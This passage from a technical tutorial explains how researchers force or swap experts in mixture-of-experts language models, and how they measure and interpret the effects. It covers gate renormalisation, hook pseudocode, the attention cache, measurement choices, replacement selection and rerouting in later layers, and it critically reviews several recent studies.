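The formulas for suppression and whole-set replacement assume that the chosen experts' weights sum to one. OLMoE computes softmax over all of a layer's experts and uses the chosen experts' shares without rescaling them, so changing one score changes every expert's weight. In the invented layer, B has a weight of 0.22 under this rule. Lowering A's score to −1.0 shrinks the denominator and raises B's weight to 0.53, more than doubling its contribution although its own score is unchanged. The alternative is to compute the shares from the original scores and only then exclude A. B stays at 0.22, but the total weight of the two experts that run falls from 0.83 to 0.36. Both methods have side effects, so the researcher has to state which one applies.

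Forcing an expert can change the chosen experts' total weight, as Athmaram and colleagues found when they moved an experiment from Qwen3-30B-A3B to OLMoE. In Qwen3, they pushed the colon in Python code such as "total:" onto the expert path that the model uses for colons in clock times, by adding a constant to one expert's score in each of 32 layers. The model began to write digits where it would have written Python types. The same constant had no such effect in OLMoE, where it raised the chosen experts' total weight from about 0.4 to about 0.98. When they rescaled the weights to keep the usual total, the share of digits in the text rose from 4 to 28 per cent. The effect was still much cruder than in Qwen3, since only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Without the rescaling, however, routing would have appeared to have no influence.

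Their experiments with Qwen3 also test the effects of an expert's identity and its weight separately. They forced either the experts typical of religious words or random experts into the chosen sets while the model read neutral prompts. At a weight of 0.42, about what a top-ranked expert normally gets, the religion experts raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its usual level. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, this increase disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability at any weight. In forced routing, a replacement expert inserted at a very low weight may therefore appear harmless or useless regardless of what it computes.

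These were the weights before the model rescaled them to about 0.55 and 0.27. To give a replacement exactly the old weight, the researcher should set the weight after any rescaling.

### Putting the override into the code

The override is a hook, a piece of code that runs each time the model reaches a particular component. The following pseudocode replaces the routed part of a layer and uses the model's own routing everywhere except at layer `L` and position `P`.

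```
# a = tested expert, r = named replacement, R = replacement set

def routed_output(layer, position, u):
    s = router[layer](u)              # one score per expert
    S = top_k(s)                      # the router's choice
    g = gate(s, S)                    # the model's own weighting rule

    if layer == L and position == P:
        assert a in S
        if mode == "plain removal":
            g[a] = 0
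        if mode == "renormalised removal":
            total = sum(g)
            g[a] = 0
            g = g * total / sum(g)
        if mode == "suppression":
            s[a] = min(s) - 1
            S = top_k(s)
            g = gate(s, S)
        if mode == "named replacement":
            assert r not in S
            S = S - {a} + {r}
            g[r] = g[a]
        if mode == "whole set":
            S = R
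            g = gate(s, R)

    return sum(g[i] * expert[layer][i](u) for i in S)
```

The two `assert` lines stop the run if the tested expert was never active, or if the replacement was already active and would count twice. Shared experts don't appear because the model adds their output separately.

A few checks catch most mistakes. Replacing the whole set with the router's own set as `R` should reproduce the original logits. After any other override, the log should contain the intended experts and weights at the target and match the original run in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues also confirmed that the model returned to its original state after each swap, which catches a hook that stays attached and affects the next run.

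### One position or many, one layer or many

The pseudocode changes one layer at one position, as Lu and colleagues do. Other interventions are much wider. Bandarkar and colleagues suppress a group of experts from many layers together, on average 17 per question in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 20 in GLM-4.5-Air, and then ask the question again. If the model now fails, the group mattered, but the result doesn't tie the effect to a particular expert, layer or word.

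When an override is applied at every position in a model that renormalises, suppressing an expert directly changes only the tokens for which the router had chosen it, while forcing an expert in changes every token. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs for one token in 16, so forcing it in throughout a 16-token prompt would raise its use from about one token to all 16.

The effect of swapping experts in several layers at once is not just the sum of the single-layer effects. Xu and colleagues swapped experts in three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, one at a time, in pairs and all together. In Qwen, the joint swaps changed the logit difference by 0.108 on average, and the sum of the single-layer effects differed from the joint effect by 0.048 on average, nearly half as much. In Gemma, the average change was 0.401 and the average error was 0.091. Even the single swaps were not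 quite isolated, because Xu and colleagues fixed the other two layers to their original experts.

Suppressing many experts at once also disturbs the model in general ways. Wang and colleagues found that suppressing the experts they had selected shortened the model's answers, while suppressing random sets of the same size lengthened them in 14 of 16 combinations of model and test, often with lower accuracy. A change in behaviour after suppressing a large group can therefore come from the size of the disturbance.

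### The prompt, the generated text and the attention cache

If the model writes more than one token, the researcher must also decide when to stop the override. In the clock-time experiment, Athmaram and colleagues compared several schedules over 12 generated tokens. Without steering, digits made up 8.5 per cent of the text. Steering only the first token raised this to 21 per cent, steering the first four raised it to 60 per cent, and steering all 12 raised it to 79 per cent. They attribute this to earlier digits making later ones more likely.

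If forcing a different expert changes the first answer token from "Ottawa" to "Toronto", the model may go on to describe Toronto even after its normal routing returns. The later text then shows how the model responds to a wrong word in its context, and provides little more evidence about the expert.

A brief override can also have lasting effects through the attention cache, which stores the vectors at every layer and position that later positions will read through attention. Suppose the researcher overrides the expert choice in layer 20 at the final "of" in "The capital of Canada is the city of". Attention comes before the experts in each layer, so the stored vectors for "of" stay the same up to and including layer 20. From layer 21 on, the model computes them from the altered residual stream, and tokens generated later read these altered vectors even though the override has ended.

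The stored vectors for "Canada" and the other earlier words are unchanged in every layer, so attention after layer 20 can still retrieve whatever the unmodified model computed at "Canada". If the answer stays the same, the expert may have been irrelevant, or the model may have retrieved the same information again a few layers later.

After overriding the expert at "Canada", the researcher has to rerun all later positions from layer 21 on, because reusing their stored vectors from the original run would hide much of the effect.

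The cache also causes a common programming error. A model usually processes the prompt in one pass and then generates one token per pass, so a hook that edits "the last position in this pass" acts on the end of the prompt, as intended, and then on every new token. Counting positions from the start of the text, as the pseudocode does with `P`, avoids this.

### Measuring what happened to the answer

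The logit difference is the most sensitive of the usual measures, but it depends on which wrong answer is used as the foil. Xu and colleagues use the strongest competitor in the unmodified run and keep it fixed, because switching competitors partway would itself cause jumps in the difference. Lu and colleagues use the false answer that CounterFact supplies, which can be far-fetched, like "Milan" for the location of a road in Virginia. A shift towards Milan is still measurable, but it is less likely to change the answer than an equal shift towards Maryland. Reporting the two logits alongside their difference helps show whether a drop comes from a lower logit for the correct answer or a higher one for the foil.

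Measuring small effects also requires enough numerical precision. In the main comparison by Xu and colleagues, which mixed single and joint swaps on multiple-choice questions, the logit difference changed by an average of 0.08 to 0.12 for Qwen and 0.23 to 0.30 for Gemma, depending on the question set. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If the logits lie in that range, rounding alone can hide the effect of a typical swap or double its apparent size. Xu and colleagues used 32-bit numbers for their main experiments.

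Probability takes all competing tokens into account, so the correct answer's probability also falls when the model switches to an answer that nobody chose as the foil. But probability can mislead when it is close to 0 or 1. When Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts on prompts about clock times, the model initially gave the expected kind of token a probability of 99.98 per cent. Dividing the odds by 20, which corresponds to a fall of 3 in a logit difference, would have lowered that only to 99.6 per cent. Near 0, ratios make small changes look large. Steering towards religion multiplied the probability of religious words by seven, but only from 0.12 to 0.83 per cent. Steering towards money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the level under random experts, but the model's text contained no more of them.

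Hu and colleagues use the loss, which is less compressed than probability for rare tokens. But when an answer is nearly certain, the loss barely changes until the odds have fallen a long way.

Rank is the position of the true answer among all tokens. It shows whether other tokens have become more likely than the answer, but not by how much. The answer can stay in first place while its lead shrinks from 5 to 0.1, or drop hundreds of places among tokens that all have negligible probability.

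Checking whether the top-ranked token changes is the most direct test of whether the model lost the fact, but it misses many small effects. The average swap moves the logit difference by 0.1 to 0.3, which would usually not erase a lead of 1, the minimum that Lu and colleagues required. Different measures can also give very different results for the same intervention. When Lu and colleagues put the most helpful expert's output back into damaged runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the logit difference rose by 0.46 on average, and the true token's probability improved in 67 per cent of cases and its rank in 66 per cent, but it never reached first place.

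A model's top token can change while its answer stays right. Asked for the capital of Canada, a model might switch from "Ottawa" to "The" and continue "The capital is Ottawa". Grading the full text avoids counting this as a loss. Bandarkar and colleagues let the model answer freely and had Qwen3-30B-A3B mark each answer right or wrong. They estimate that about 2 per cent of verdicts differ between runs even without any intervention. When they suppressed random experts in the Qwen model, 4.4 per cent of right answers became wrong and 3.2 per cent of wrong answers became right. Losing an answer in a single run is therefore weak evidence that an expert is necessary, and counting only losses would overstate the damage. The grader can also make mistakes, and marking answers only as right or wrong misses any weakening too small to cause an error.

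Answers of several tokens complicate every measure except grading. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its parts, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(\text{answer}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{prompt},\ \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{t-1}).$$

To compute the log-probability of the correct answer, the researcher feeds that answer to the model token by token. The first token largely settles the answer, so most of the effect should appear there, and averaging over all tokens dilutes it. Answers of different lengths are also hard to compare, because each additional token can only lower the total.

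The first token can't distinguish the answer from the foil if they share it. "New Delhi" and "New York" both begin with "New", so their logit difference there is zero whichever expert runs. The model chooses between them at the next token, which it predicts from the position of "New". An override limited to the final prompt token can affect that choice only through the attention cache. Testing the expert directly requires moving the override one position later, to "New".

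## How does a forced route differ from one the router chooses?

If forcing a different expert at the final "of" changes the answer from "Ottawa" to "Toronto", the tested expert may have supplied something necessary for the correct answer. The replacement expert may also have caused the error, because forcing the route runs it under conditions that were rare in its training.

A forced route can give an expert a kind of input that the router never sent it in training. Jin and colleagues derive the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each parameter, for a single token at a single layer. It is zero for the parameters of every expert that did not run. If the router never picked an expert for a preposition after "city", that expert learned nothing from those tokens, although it may have learned something relevant from others.

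Forcing a route can also give an expert an unusual gate weight or combine it with unusual experts. An expert that usually runs at a weight of 0.05 contributes eight times its usual amount if the override runs it at 0.4. Because the layer adds up the outputs of all its active experts, training adjusts each expert to the ones that usually run with it. If those experts normally offset part of its output, running it without them may make the layer's output worse.

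Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, measured how unfamiliar inputs are to a set of experts. For each expert, they found the 128 main directions in which the vectors normally routed to it vary. They then measured what share of a new token's vector, by squared length, lay outside the directions of all the experts in a set. In three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, this share was 21 to 29 per cent for the set that the router chose, and 27 to 35 per cent for sets of the same size whose experts had similar workloads. The alternative set fitted worse in all 18 layers they tested across six models, and the typical share outside was 28 per cent larger. Forced routes are therefore a poorer fit, usually by a modest margin. However, this measure covers only the inputs, and an expert can still produce a harmful output from a familiar input.

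### Choosing a replacement

Replacing a chosen expert with the runner-up, the highest-scoring expert the router didn't choose, usually gives the least unfamiliar route. Tian and colleagues compared the two experts while holding the gate weight and the higher-ranked experts fixed. In all 39 combinations of model, layer and rank, the chosen expert covered more of what the higher-ranked experts had left uncovered. In the last layer of OLMoE, its advantage was 3.8 percentage points at the second rank but only 0.05 points at the eighth, where the runner-up fits the token about as well as the expert it replaces.

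*HDA-MoE* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running mixture-of-experts models on specialised memory chips, replaced each chosen expert with one ranked just below the cut-off and measured how far the layer's routed sum changed direction. Excluding replacements of the top-ranked expert, the cosine similarity between the original and altered sums averaged 0.949 across four models, where 1 means the same direction. The paper concludes that the lower-ranked experts are highly substitutable. But 0.949 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If the two sums are equally long, the difference between them is about a third as long as either, which could be enough to change a close answer. The replacement also kept its own gate weight, usually lower than that of the expert it replaced, so the similarity may partly reflect how little the replacement contributed.

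Replacing the top-ranked expert changed the sum more. *MoE-CORE* (2026), which describes a system for computers with too little memory to hold every expert, restricts swaps accordingly. If a chosen expert is missing from fast memory, the system can run a nearby runner-up at the missing expert's weight, but only if the missing expert's score was close to the cut-off. Testing a top-ranked expert falls outside that range, so even the runner-up may be a poor substitute.

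A random expert is likely to be even less suitable, and testing many random experts is more informative than testing one. If the model stops answering "Ottawa" with most of the 120 unchosen experts in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer, the likelier cause is the absence of the original expert, since so many substitutes are unlikely to all be harmful. If it fails with only three, those three are the likelier cause. Tian and colleagues drew some of their controls from the eight experts closest in workload to the chosen one. This avoids comparing a busy expert with one that has processed few tokens and may therefore be poorly trained.

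Instead of running another expert, the researcher can also replace the tested expert's output with its mean output over many other tokens, scaled by the original gate weight. This keeps whatever the expert contributes on every input and removes only the part specific to this prompt. The choice of tokens matters because an average over prompts about Canada could still contain some of the evidence for "Ottawa".

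A matched replacement is an expert that does similar work to the one it replaces. *BuddyMoE* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies such pairs by how often the router picks both experts for the same token and by how similar their outputs are. If the model still answers "Ottawa" after a swap between them, the tested expert was not necessary, but the computation that both perform may still have been. Experts that the router often picks together may also do complementary rather than similar work. And if the match is already running for the token being tested, it can't serve as the replacement.

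The same system blocks swaps at tokens where a few experts hold most of the weight. It measures this with normalised entropy, computed from gate weights that sum to one:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i \in S} g_i \log g_i .$$

The normalized entropy of the routing weights is 1 when the weights are equal. For two experts, weights of 0.73 and 0.27 give 0.84, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.29. The system treats tokens with low values as sensitive, with a suggested block on swaps for the lowest 10 to 20 per cent. The value is worth recording in forced routing because an answer lost at a low-value token is more likely to involve a poor substitute expert.

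The experts that stay in place also affect the result. Tian and colleagues repeated their comparison with different higher-ranked partners, and in all 39 combinations the chosen expert's advantage over the runner-up was larger than with its actual partners. The actual partners already covered many of the same directions. Replacing one expert can therefore understate what it does, because its partners may make up for part of the loss. They don't always do so, as adding the next-ranked expert clearly improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases. The other 15 were inconclusive.

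### Training never scores the routes not taken

One might expect any forced route to be worse than the router's own, since training optimised the router. Yoon and colleagues argue that training gives no such guarantee. Let $C$ be the loss on the next token and $y$ the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to expert $j$'s router score is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_y C \cdot \bigl(E_j(u) - y\bigr) & \text{if } j \in S,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } j \notin S. \end{cases}$$

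For a chosen expert, the bracket is the difference between its output and the sum. If moving the sum towards that output would lower the loss, the product is negative and training raises the expert's score. For an unchosen expert, the gradient is zero because the model never computed its output. Training can therefore rebalance the eight experts that ran, but the gradient doesn't indicate whether another eight would have predicted the token better.

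Most mixture-of-experts models also train with a load-balancing rule, which discourages the router from overusing a few experts. Yoon and colleagues show that the usual versions depend only on the router's scores and how often each expert runs. These rules can increase the use of neglected experts, but they don't measure which expert would have helped with a particular token.

This argument describes a single training step. If a chosen expert keeps raising the loss, its score falls until another expert replaces it, so the router does try other routes over many steps. Yoon and colleagues point to earlier studies in which routing settled early in training, which would limit how many routes are tried. Even then, the argument only shows that training could miss better routes, and experiments are needed to find out whether any exist.

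### How good are the routes not taken?

Yoon and colleagues ran the whole-set replacement described earlier on the models' correct solutions to 100 difficult mathematics problems. They scored the router's set and the 32 sampled sets by the probability the model gave to the solution's next token when using each set. They classed a token as confident if its average probability under the sampled sets was above 90 per cent, ambiguous if it was 50 to 90, and fragile if it was 50 or below. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

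| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability under the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gain, in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

On confident tokens, the choice of route hardly mattered. On fragile tokens, the best set of experts was almost always one the router had not chosen, and it raised the probability by 20.4 points. This gain was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and in a middle layer (12.8). It was similar on two sets of competition mathematics problems (19.4 and 19.0) and on graduate-level science questions (21.2).

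The last layers of the other three models also had better routes for fragile tokens.

| Model | Fragile tokens | Router's set is best | Probability, router's set | Probability, best set | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 0.6% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 24.9 |
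| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 6.4% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 20.8 |

Yoon and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens. The router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8 per cent of the time, which looks worse than the 3 per cent expected from a random pick. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B it was among the ten best 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.3 per cent by chance, so it seems to be a middling set, with the sampled ones scattered on either side. In OLMoE, the router's set did better, giving fragile tokens 57.3 per cent on average, whereas the sampled sets by definition averaged no more than 50.

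Selection can also produce much of the gain. The experiment picks the best of the 32 sets by scoring each one against the correct next token, which a router doesn't have. If the probabilities under the sampled sets followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would beat their average by about 21 points through selection alone. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that the actual token may have been a lucky choice. A low probability could then mean that several continuations were reasonable and the routing was fine.

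The sampled sets also usually share some experts with the router's set. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sampling draws eight experts from 32. Even if all 32 had equal scores, a sampled set would share two experts with the router's set on average, and unequal scores increase the overlap. The small effects on confident tokens may therefore understate the effect of a completely different set.

The strongest response to the selection problem is a second experiment, in which Yoon and colleagues retrained only the router in the last layer, which holds less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters. For tokens to which the model gave a probability below about 90 per cent, they sampled alternative sets of experts, took the set with the lowest loss and trained the router to prefer it to its current choice. They used about 2,200 correct solutions for each model, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. They then tested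 the models on new problems with ordinary routing and no access to the answers, so any improvement could not have come from selecting the best set in hindsight.

Yoon and colleagues tested both models on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each, and estimated the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts would be correct. The retrained router did slightly better for most values of $K$, and for some the 95 per cent confidence bands did not overlap. They call this a minimal check that better routing is possible, which is fair. The bands account for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of problems. The experiment also compares only the original and retrained routers, so any extra training on correct mathematics might have helped as much.

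On the original solutions, the retrained router's set was the best of the 33 for 1.9 per cent of fragile tokens, up from 0.6 per cent before retraining. But its average probability on fragile tokens fell from 37.5 to 35.0 per cent, and the average across all tokens stayed close to 90 per cent. The better rankings therefore did little to improve prediction on the same text. The token groups differed slightly before and after retraining because the sampled sets also changed.

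The results on fragile tokens suggest caution in interpreting forced routing when the model is unsure of its answer. If the model gives "Ottawa" a probability of only 40 per cent, many expert swaps could raise or lower that figure, even if the tested expert has nothing to do with Canada. Losing an answer is stronger evidence that the expert is necessary when the model was nearly certain of that answer, though this still needs to be tested on factual prompts.

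### Boosting experts that the router scored low

Yoon and colleagues studied mostly mathematics. Hu and colleagues similarly claim that a model may hold a rare fact in an expert that the router scores too low to run. They try to get such experts to run with a method called Counterfactual Routing. It scores each expert by how much the loss rises when that expert is removed and the remaining experts' weights are renormalised, averaged over the hard-to-predict tokens for which the router had chosen that expert.

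Hu and colleagues rescale each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1, multiply them by 0.1, and add them to the router's probabilities before choosing the experts. They also run more experts in layers that seem important for hard tokens and fewer in others, keeping the total about the same.

Accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points across three models and six measures from three factual benchmarks. The gain was 1.9 points for both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and 5.4 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Two measures from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, account for most of the DeepSeek gain (11.7 and 16.8 points). The average gain across the other 16 results is 1.7 points. On TriviaQA, which is closest to plain factual recall, accuracy changed by +1.2 points for Qwen, +3.7 for GPT-OSS and −0.4 for DeepSeek.

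Moving the budget between layers explains only part of the improvement. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this change alone raised the average by 0.4 points, while boosting experts raised it by 1.3. Hu and colleagues report this breakdown only for Qwen, so the source of the much larger DeepSeek gain is unclear.

The boosting result doesn't show that an expert held the missing fact. The method scores an expert only on tokens where the router had already chosen it, then boosts it by the same amount on every prompt. A high score shows that the expert was useful on those tokens, but it is no evidence that the expert stores the answer to a new question. The scores also rest on little data. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 tokens of web text and treated the 100 with the highest loss as hard. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average expert runs for one token in 16, so its score comes from about six of the hard tokens, some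 of which may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to facts.

The method can add as much as 0.1, which is large compared with the average router probability of less than 0.008 in a model with 128 experts. A simpler explanation is that running a few generally useful experts more often helps with factual questions. To show that a particular expert held a particular fact, Hu and colleagues would need to find that forcing in that expert alone restores the answer and that forcing in similar experts does not.

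Their random control is also hard to interpret. They describe it as activating random experts within the budget, but it lowered Qwen's factual average only from 48.0 to 44.0 per cent and its school mathematics score from 86.4 to 75.2 per cent. Random selection ruined next-token prediction in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*. The models and tests differ, but a model damaged that badly would be unlikely to solve three quarters of the mathematics problems. The control may have left much of the normal routing in place.

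### An override that improves answers

Overrides can also improve answers when they target experts more selectively. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports that models tend to do better in a language when their middle layers route its text much as they route English. The researchers looked for experts that ran more often on English mathematics or medical text than on general text, then made the router favour those experts when the model answered questions in other languages.

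In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one experiment boosted 22 mathematics experts in layers 8 to 35 by adding half a standard deviation of the layer's scores to each expert's score. Average accuracy on school mathematics in ten languages rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent. It rose from 57.5 to 58.9 per cent in Phi-3.5-MoE, which runs two experts per layer, and from 68.9 to 71.5 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. On medical questions in 13 languages, the gains were between 0.7 and 1.0 points.

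In the GPT-OSS mathematics experiment, the researchers forced nine experts to run at every token, although some had run on as few as 35 per cent of the tokens in English mathematics text. Average accuracy still improved, so using an expert on tokens where it would not normally run does not necessarily do harm overall. The researchers tuned the selection threshold and the type of boost for each model and task, so part of the gain may come from picking the settings that worked. Despite the higher averages, accuracy in Thai fell from 84.8 to 80.4 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and English mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models.

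The choice of layers mattered most. The same kind of boost applied slightly outside the middle layers reduced accuracy significantly, and random routing changes were generally harmful too. Suppressing experts never improved the results, although the models tolerated the loss of many language-specific experts in the middle layers.

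## How do later layers change the result?

If a researcher replaces one expert in layer 20 (counting from 0) of Qwen3-30B-A3B, at the final "of" in the Canada prompt, the model still runs 27 more layers before it scores "Ottawa". Those layers can repair or amplify the damage. Their routers can also switch to other experts, which can make the model lose the answer even when the swap alone would not. The final logit difference combines all of these effects.

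### Following one swap forward

The swap changes the vector that layer 20 outputs at "of". Attention in the next layer uses this vector to determine how strongly to read from each earlier position. The model may therefore gather more or less information from "Canada" than in the unmodified run, even though the vectors stored for "Canada" are the same.

The next router also receives a changed input. Call the change in that input $\delta$, and let $w_i$ be the row of the router's matrix that produces expert $i$'s score. An unchosen expert $j$ overtakes a chosen expert $i$ if

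$$(w_j - w_i) \cdot \delta > s_i - s_j .$$

Raising every expert's score equally does not change which experts the router chooses, but a tiny change in the scores can if two experts are nearly tied.

These switches are abrupt because two tied experts have the same score, so the new expert enters at the weight the old one had. If eight experts share a total weight of one, the lowest-ranked has at most an eighth, but in Mixtral, which runs two, it can have up to half. A switch between nearly tied experts can therefore change a Mixtral layer's output much more than it would in a model that runs eight.

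Normalisation also rescales parts of the vector that the swap didn't change. The model divides the vector by its overall size before each attention step, each feed-forward step and the final conversion to logits. If a swap shrinks the vector by 10 per cent, every unaffected part is 11 per cent larger after normalisation. Evidence for "Ottawa" that contributed 1.8 to the logit difference then contributes 2.0, although no layer has added anything. The last normalisation multiplies the whole logit difference by a positive number, so it can widen or narrow the gap between "Ottawa" and "Toronto" but can't reverse their order.

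### Free and frozen later routing

The researcher runs the swap twice to find out how much of the result comes from later layers using different experts. In one run, with free later routing, the later routers choose experts based on the altered vectors. In the other, with frozen later routing, the later layers use the experts recorded in the run without the swap.

Let $\Delta(e, \pi)$ be the logit difference when expert $e$ (the tested expert $a$ or its replacement $r$) runs at the tested place and the later layers follow the routes $\pi$. The untouched run has the routes $\pi_0$, and the later routers choose the routes $\pi_1$ after the swap. Then

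$$\text{total effect} = \Delta(r, \pi_1) - \Delta(a, \pi_0),$$

$$\text{effect under frozen routing} = \Delta(r, \pi_0) - \Delta(a, \pi_0).$$

The total effect minus the frozen effect is $\Delta(r, \pi_1) - \Delta(r, \pi_0)$, the contribution of rerouting. In both invented cases below, the untouched model favours "Ottawa" over "Toronto" by 2.0.

| | Rerouting helps | Rerouting harms |
|---|---|---|
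| Untouched run | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Swap, free later routing | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Swap, frozen later routing | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Total effect | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| Effect under frozen routing | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Contribution of rerouting | +1.2 | −2.0 |

When rerouting helps, swapping the expert causes a loss of 2.4 if the later experts stay the same, and the later routers halve that loss by choosing different experts. "Ottawa" stays ahead of "Toronto" with free routing but not with frozen routing. When rerouting harms, the swap alone causes a loss of only 1.0, which would not have changed the model's answer. The later routers' new choices cause the other two thirds of the total loss.

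In both cases, the two treatments therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the expert is necessary. Free routing tests whether the model can do without the expert at that point when later layers choose their experts as usual, while frozen routing tests whether the rest of the original expert path can produce the answer without it.

Even with routing frozen, attention and the later experts compute from altered vectors, so the result includes more than the tested expert's own contribution. Suppose that, in the case where rerouting helps, the change in the expert's output would directly lower the logit difference by 1.8. The frozen result of −2.4 would then mean that the later layers amplified the loss by 0.6. Rerouting recovered 1.2, so amplification and recovery can occur in the same run.

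### Freezing is also forced routing

Frozen routing can send vectors to later experts that the routers would not have chosen for them. This forces the routing in up to 27 later layers in the example, and the experts there may produce poor outputs from unfamiliar input. If the loss is larger under frozen routing than under free routing, free routing may have repaired the damage, or freezing may have caused some damage itself. The second explanation is less likely if free routing would have changed only a few low-weight experts.

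Xu and colleagues kept the later experts fixed but let the model recompute their gate weights. Copying the original weights as well would remove another way for the later layers to respond, and could change the result.

A router with fixed parameters can still choose different experts if its inputs change. *GRIP* (2026), which describes a method for removing knowledge from mixture-of-experts models, makes this point about training, where changes to earlier experts alter the inputs to later routers. A forced-routing test changes no parameters, but forcing a different expert can also alter those inputs, so the code has to impose the recorded experts at each layer to keep the later routes fixed.

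A third run helps to interpret the other two. It keeps the original expert but forces the later layers to use the routes from the swapped run, which gives $\Delta(a, \pi_1)$. In the case where rerouting does harm, a result of 0.0 would mean that the new routes lower $\Delta$ by 2.0 even with the original expert in place. A result of +1.9 would mean that the new routes do harm only in combination with the replacement's output.

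Where rerouting helps, the third run can help test whether the later experts are repairing damage from the swap. If it gives +3.2, the new later experts favour "Ottawa" by an extra 1.2 whether or not anything was damaged. If it gives +2.0, they help only after the swap, which fits repair better. The third run also forces the routing, so a low result could again come from experts receiving unsuitable inputs.

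A check that takes less compute recomputes only one router. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) applies this check to a model whose routers receive an extra stored signal. The experiment weakens that signal and counts how often the router's two highest-scoring experts change, but does not pass the new choice on to later layers. This can identify routing decisions that are easy to change, but it doesn't measure the effect on the answer.

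### How much rerouting does a swap cause?

Xu and colleagues compared free and frozen routing on 24 multiple-choice questions, with 32 joint swaps per question, each replacing an expert in two or three layers. With free routing, expert selection changed in at least one other later layer in 91.5 per cent of the joint swaps in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 83.5 per cent in Gemma-4-26B-A4B. On average, it changed in 3.2 layers in Qwen and 2.3 in Gemma.

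Freezing the later experts reduced the average size of the effect only slightly, to 91 per cent of its original value in Qwen and 93 per cent in Gemma.

The ratio does not measure how much of a swap's effect comes from rerouting, and Xu and colleagues warn against using it to conclude that rerouting accounts for less than a tenth. In the two invented cases, the total effects have an average size of 2.1 and the frozen effects an average size of 1.7, a ratio of 81 per cent. Yet rerouting moved the result by 1.2 in one case and by 2.0 in the other. These two contributions have opposite signs, so they partly cancel when the effects are averaged.

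Another of their results suggests that rerouting often matters for individual swaps. Imagine sliding gradually from the original expert's output, at $t = 0$, to the replacement's, at $t = 1$, and let $f(t)$ be the logit difference along the way. If the later routers switch experts at the points $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_J$, then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\, dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \bigl[ f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-) \bigr].$$

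The integral adds up the smooth changes in $f$, and the sum adds up the jumps at the switches. A prediction based only on derivatives, which measure how fast $f$ changes at a given point, can capture the smooth changes but misses the jumps.

When later experts are frozen, the result has no jumps, and a prediction from derivatives at five points was almost exact, with an average error of 0.0002 in Qwen and 0.0014 in Gemma. With free routing, the errors were 0.055 and 0.122, about half of the average effect in Qwen and 30 per cent in Gemma. Using 20 points instead of five barely helped. Expert switches in later layers therefore seem to change the result of a typical swap considerably, sometimes up and sometimes down. The test used multiple-choice questions and the effects were mostly small, so these switches could matter more or less for factual recall.

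Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the jumps, which reduced the error by 22 to 63 per cent, depending on the model and question set. But the predictor currently takes more computation than running the altered model, so for forced routing it is simpler to run both versions of the swap.

### How earlier experts influence later routers

A router's input is a rescaled sum of everything earlier layers have added, so each expert's score is also a sum, with one contribution from each earlier component. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this to trace routing in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*. They measured a component's influence on a router by how much its contribution varies between experts, since adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change the routing.

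After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually influenced the router more than attention outputs did. Swapping an expert therefore changes one of the main inputs to later routing.

A few experts influence later routing far more than the rest. In OLMoE, Li and colleagues removed each layer-1 expert's contribution from the router scores in layers 5, 10 and 15, and recorded how far the chosen experts moved in the ranking. Expert 9 had the largest effect in all three layers, while the other 63 barely changed the ranking. Setting expert 9's output to zero also removed most of layer 4's usual influence on later routing. Li and colleagues conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 in layer 4, and that the two then influence later layers together.

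An expert that influences routing throughout the later layers complicates a test of necessity. Replacing it could stop the model from answering "Ottawa" even if the expert has nothing to do with Canada. Running the same swap on unrelated facts would help to reveal this, because accuracy on those should drop too.

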